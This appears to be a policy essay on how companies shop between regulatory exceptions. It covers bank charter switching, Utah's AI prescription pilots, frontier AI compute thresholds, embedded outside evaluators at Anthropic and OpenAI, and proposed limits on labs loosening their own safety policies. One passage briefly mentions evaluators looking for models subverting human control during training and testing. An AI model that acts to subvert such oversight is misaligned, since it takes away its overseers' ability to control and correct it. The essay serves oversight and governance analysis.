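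Rule 152 raises the expected penalty for combining exemptions, but it doesn't affect a company that picks the least demanding exemption and stays with it. Its success is hard to measure because there is no public record when a lawyer tells a client to wait a month. The rule burdens companies that genuinely need two offerings, though the SEC has reduced that burden over time. An earlier safe harbour under Regulation D required a gap of six months.

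California's SB 53 adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and legislators could count releases together in the same way. A developer might give a model to selected partners "for evaluation", then to the public as an "experimental" version, and later as a finished product. Under such a rule, its safety report would be due once the combined number of users passed a limit, whatever the developer called each release.

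### No switching under scrutiny

A bank in trouble with one supervisor has a reason to look for another. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, bars regulators from approving a bank's switch between a state and a national charter while the bank is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding with a supervisor about a significant problem. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, calls the practice this ban targets "charter shopping". The ban removes the main benefit of switching, which is leaving the old order behind.

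The law allows an exception if the new supervisor sends the existing supervisors a plan for dealing with the problem, gives them 30 days to object, and carries out the plan after the conversion.

United Texas Bank used this exception in May 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking had issued an order against it in August 2024, after examiners found serious weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. The order was still in force when the bank applied for a national charter in November 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, approved the conversion in *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), which required the bank to accept a new order with "substantively similar" terms within three business days of converting. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it didn't object, and the Texas department didn't object either.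 Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented because he saw no compelling reason for an exception.

Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the regulators in August demanding that the OCC revoke the charter. She pointed out that the new order appeared to drop the old one's separate corporate governance requirements, including those on board members' qualifications. The OCC had set some governance conditions for the period before the conversion, such as a veto over new directors, so it may have thought it had already dealt with part of the problem.

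According to Warren, regulators have granted only a few such exceptions since 2010, so section 612 probably deters troubled banks from switching. But the case shows that companies can also shop for the exception to a rule against shopping. The agency that grants it may also have an incentive to agree, since fees from national banks fund the OCC. A bank can also try to switch before regulators issue an order. According to an OCC bulletin (2012), a 2009 policy on conversions, which regulators kept in force, covers a broader range of circumstances than section 612.

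The AI equivalent would stop a developer from weakening a disputed promise, or moving it out of its legal framework, for any model that a regulator is investigating. An investigation can last for years, so the freeze should cover only that model and let the developer correct a bad rule for later ones.

### One decision-maker for every exception

If one independent body decided every request and always asked for the same evidence, a company would gain little by presenting its case as a low-risk classification instead of a waiver request, because the delay and the chance of refusal would be the same. In the earlier invented example, sending self-classification through the waiver process would raise the cost of the cheapest path from $11 million to $38 million. California moved partway toward this system when it put doctors' vaccine exemptions under state review, although the pandemic obscured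 the effect.

The closest example in AI is Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can sign agreements that adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. It can do this in any industry, after consulting the agency that normally enforces the rule.

The arrangement caused a dispute in April 2026, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned only afterwards of an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before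 launch, and it promised to involve the board more in future.

The office had taken medical advice, but from advisers it had chosen. If Doctronic had also needed the board's permission, the board could have insisted on changes. Having one office decide every exemption therefore removes second opinions along with the opportunity to shop, and a mistake by that office affects every type of exemption. Utah's office also has to both protect the public and foster innovation, which can conflict. An office deciding exemptions for frontier AI would need a narrower mandate. It would also have to decide claims that a rule doesn't apply at all, or companies could avoid it by making that claim.

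### What a public register could show

A register makes exceptions more public. If it covers every exception path, it also helps regulators and researchers see whether companies are moving between them. Each entry would need to list the company, model, path, reason, expiry date and any earlier request for the same model.

| What the register shows | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Number of users of each path, every year | Whether users moved after a path closed |
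| Earlier requests for the same model | Whether a company classified its model as low-risk after an official had refused a waiver |
| Start date and renewals | Whether a temporary permission has become routine |
| The full reason | Whether companies give different accounts of similar products |
| Computation, revenue or test score | Whether models or companies cluster just below a threshold |

The second row would be especially useful. FDA records, for instance, don't show how many companies withdrew a food-safety notice and then sold the ingredient anyway. The EU's database will show which condition a company relied on, but not the company's reasoning.

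Published documents can show details that a count would miss. Warren could identify the missing governance terms at United Texas Bank because regulators had published both orders. A register that listed only "conversion approved, new order in place" would have hidden the difference.

The direct cost is small, but companies may object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. They could also avoid publicity by using a route the register doesn't cover. To prevent this, legislators could require entries from companies somewhat below a threshold as well as those above it. For example, a developer that trained a model on more than 10^25 operations would report the figure even if its other duties began at 10^26.

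### Permissions that get harder to renew

An expiry date makes a company justify its exception again, but it achieves little if renewal is a formality. Some EU countries granted the same pesticide derogations year after year until the ruling in C-162/21 ended the practice for expressly banned seed treatments.

Some permissions already have firm time limits. United Texas Bank's approval would have lapsed after six months if the bank hadn't converted by then, and the OCC grants extensions only in extenuating circumstances, so a company can't keep an approval in reserve. The EPA's rule on temporary turbines is tougher in one respect, because an owner who keeps a turbine in place too long loses the lighter treatment for the whole period. Neither rule makes each renewal harder to get than the last, and that design has little track record.

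A renewal wouldn't have to be very burdensome to get companies to comply fully. In the earlier example, most of the burden of full compliance came from delay, so a company already selling under a temporary permission could finish the work for the direct cost of $10 million. If renewing cost $15 million, finishing would be cheaper. But a rising fee would mainly drive out poorer companies, so later renewals should require more evidence instead. The first might require a plan and proof of progress, and a later one might require an outside review and a public hearing.

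If a manufacturer misses a deadline during a long emergency like the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators could stop sales to new users while letting existing users continue. Removing a product that hospitals rely on would make patients suffer for the manufacturer's delay.

### Looking past labels and thresholds

Some rules require officials to judge what a company did rather than how the company described it. Rule 152 doesn't protect a series of offerings that technically complies with the rule but is part of a plan to evade registration. The EU's AI Act treats software as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever purpose the manufacturer gives it. In the xAI case, a judge ruled that putting gas turbines on trailers didn't make them mobile sources.

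These tests raise the expected penalty for a misleading label. They work best when they depend on a fact that an outsider can check. A rule that treats any version that more than 10,000 people outside the company can use as a release would have covered Google's "experimental" model without an argument about Google's intentions. A ban on labels "intended to avoid" a duty would require evidence of motive, which is usually in the company's files.

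For compute thresholds, a substance test could cover a smaller model if it matched the abilities of a model already above the threshold. That would address the techniques Pistillo and Villalobos describe, as well as ordinary gains in efficiency. The drawback is that a developer can count its operations before training but can't be sure how capable the model will be. It might spend a year building a model it believed was exempt, so the duty should begin some months after the finding that the model is covered, unless the danger is immediate.

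### Relief that grows with the evidence

The remedies so far mostly make the lighter paths more burdensome. Legislators can also make a supervised path less burdensome, so fewer companies want to avoid it. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and ends on October 5, 2027. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews them afterwards every day. In the third, doctors check a weekly sample.

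Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla also can't use the relief for any service outside its approved plan, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm from the AI's output. The company, the office and the state's licensing division must all sign any change to the plan. Nolla therefore can't loosen its safeguards on its own, the way an AI developer can amend its framework.

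The pilot is too new to have results, but Doctronic's started in January. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. A State of Utah presentation reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the pilot had removed one drug from its list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase. The company has to demonstrate consistent safety before each loosening of its restrictions, which is a better trigger than a number of patients alone.

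Small early stages reveal common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the acne app made a serious error with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such error among the 500 patients in the second stage. That may be tolerable for an acne app, but it is much less so for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because one failure could be catastrophic and a trial without errors is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

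A state's permission cannot remove every requirement, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA authorisation.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

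OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It covers agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models are subverting human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

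| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC approving a bank's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk staff | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | The application and other information available to the OCC |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | Until the OCC decides, followed by regular supervision |
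| Limits on publication | Redactions in preset categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | The same as for Apollo Research | The OCC publishes its own decision |
| Power to refuse | None announced | None announced | None announced | Yes, and it can enforce its conditions |

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

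A company that sets the scope of an evaluation could direct evaluators towards areas where it expects to do well. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and Apollo Research's subject is an uncomfortable one for the company. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how much a favourable report covers.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority. The OCC could have refused United Texas Bank's application, and the bank faces legal consequences if it breaks the OCC's conditions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties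 to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this before the October agreement, which strengthened METR's right to publish but didn't give it power over a release.

Embedded evaluators make outsiders more likely to learn about a doubtful exception. A regulator can also refuse the exception, but evaluators may be better at judging technical claims. For example, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports that an official reading the public version could easily have missed. Legislators could use both by requiring an embedded evaluator's opinion before a regulator grants an exception.

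Internal bodies can also sometimes delay a release. In testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee on OpenAI's board, said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Without knowing which models were involved or why the committee asked for the delays, outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

### Two changes to a lab's policy

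A developer could adopt two of these ideas without waiting for a law. It could require the same approval for every exception in its policy and prevent amendments from loosening the rules for models already in training. Anthropic's policy is a convenient test case because its rules and past changes are public.

Equal approval would require both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to agree before Anthropic relied on a finding that a model was below a threshold, made a marginal-risk argument or amended the policy. At present, a low-risk finding needs neither body's approval, and the Trust can't block an amendment. The company would then have less reason to describe a risk as low just to avoid a more demanding procedure.

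The extra work looks manageable, since Anthropic publishes a risk report only every three to six months. A greater danger is that busy directors would approve whatever the technical staff gave them. The change would also cover only findings, marginal-risk claims and amendments, leaving out labels and favourable interpretations, which account for three of the eight choices in the record of what labs did. It would not have applied to OpenAI's reading of its safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example. Any interpretation that lets a model proceed with fewer safeguards should therefore need the same approval.

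Under the proposed delay, a weaker rule would apply only to models whose training began after the company published the rule, while a stricter rule could apply immediately. The company would have to choose its rules before it knew which ones would be inconvenient to apply to a particular model.

A delay before new wording took effect would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or postpone the release. If its technical argument was right, some of that effort would have been wasted. The new wording would still have been available for the next model.

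Developers may disagree about whether a change weakens a rule, especially when they call it a clarification. A simple solution is to assess each model already in training under both versions of the rule and publish both results. Developers may also keep training the same model for years, so the old version should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 12 months. Otherwise, a mistaken rule could remain in force for as long as developers keep building on that model.

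### Repeal, evasion and real emergencies

Rigid rules can fail because companies repeal them, find a way around them or obey them when they shouldn't. Anthropic's history gives this objection some support. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop, which was about as rigid as a voluntary commitment can be.

Equal approval makes repeal harder because the Trust could refuse, but it doesn't help if both the board and the Trust want the change. The delay would also need to apply to its own repeal, or a company could delete it and weaken another rule on the same day. Even then, the company would be free of the delay once the next training run began, though outsiders would have several months to object first. Writing the delay into a law such as SB 53 would be more secure, since a developer can't amend state law itself.

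Evasion is a bigger problem for the delay than for equal approval. A company that expects to be held to its commitments for a year may promise less from the start, and SB 53 leaves it plenty of room to do so. Legislators could set minimum content for frameworks, but that would remove some of the flexibility that made self-written frameworks attractive.

Both changes need an exception for real emergencies. If attackers exploit a flaw in a monitoring system that the policy requires, the company has to be able to switch the system off within minutes, before the board could meet. Two executives could be allowed to act immediately, but they would have to tell the board and the Trust within a day and the public within a week. The permission would end after 30 days unless the board and the Trust both renewed it, and using the exception again for the same model would need their approval in advance.

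The AI Act's urgent route for police also lets officers act before they get approval, but they must discard the results if approval is refused. That safeguard doesn't help when the action can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The emergency power should therefore never cover publishing a model's weights.
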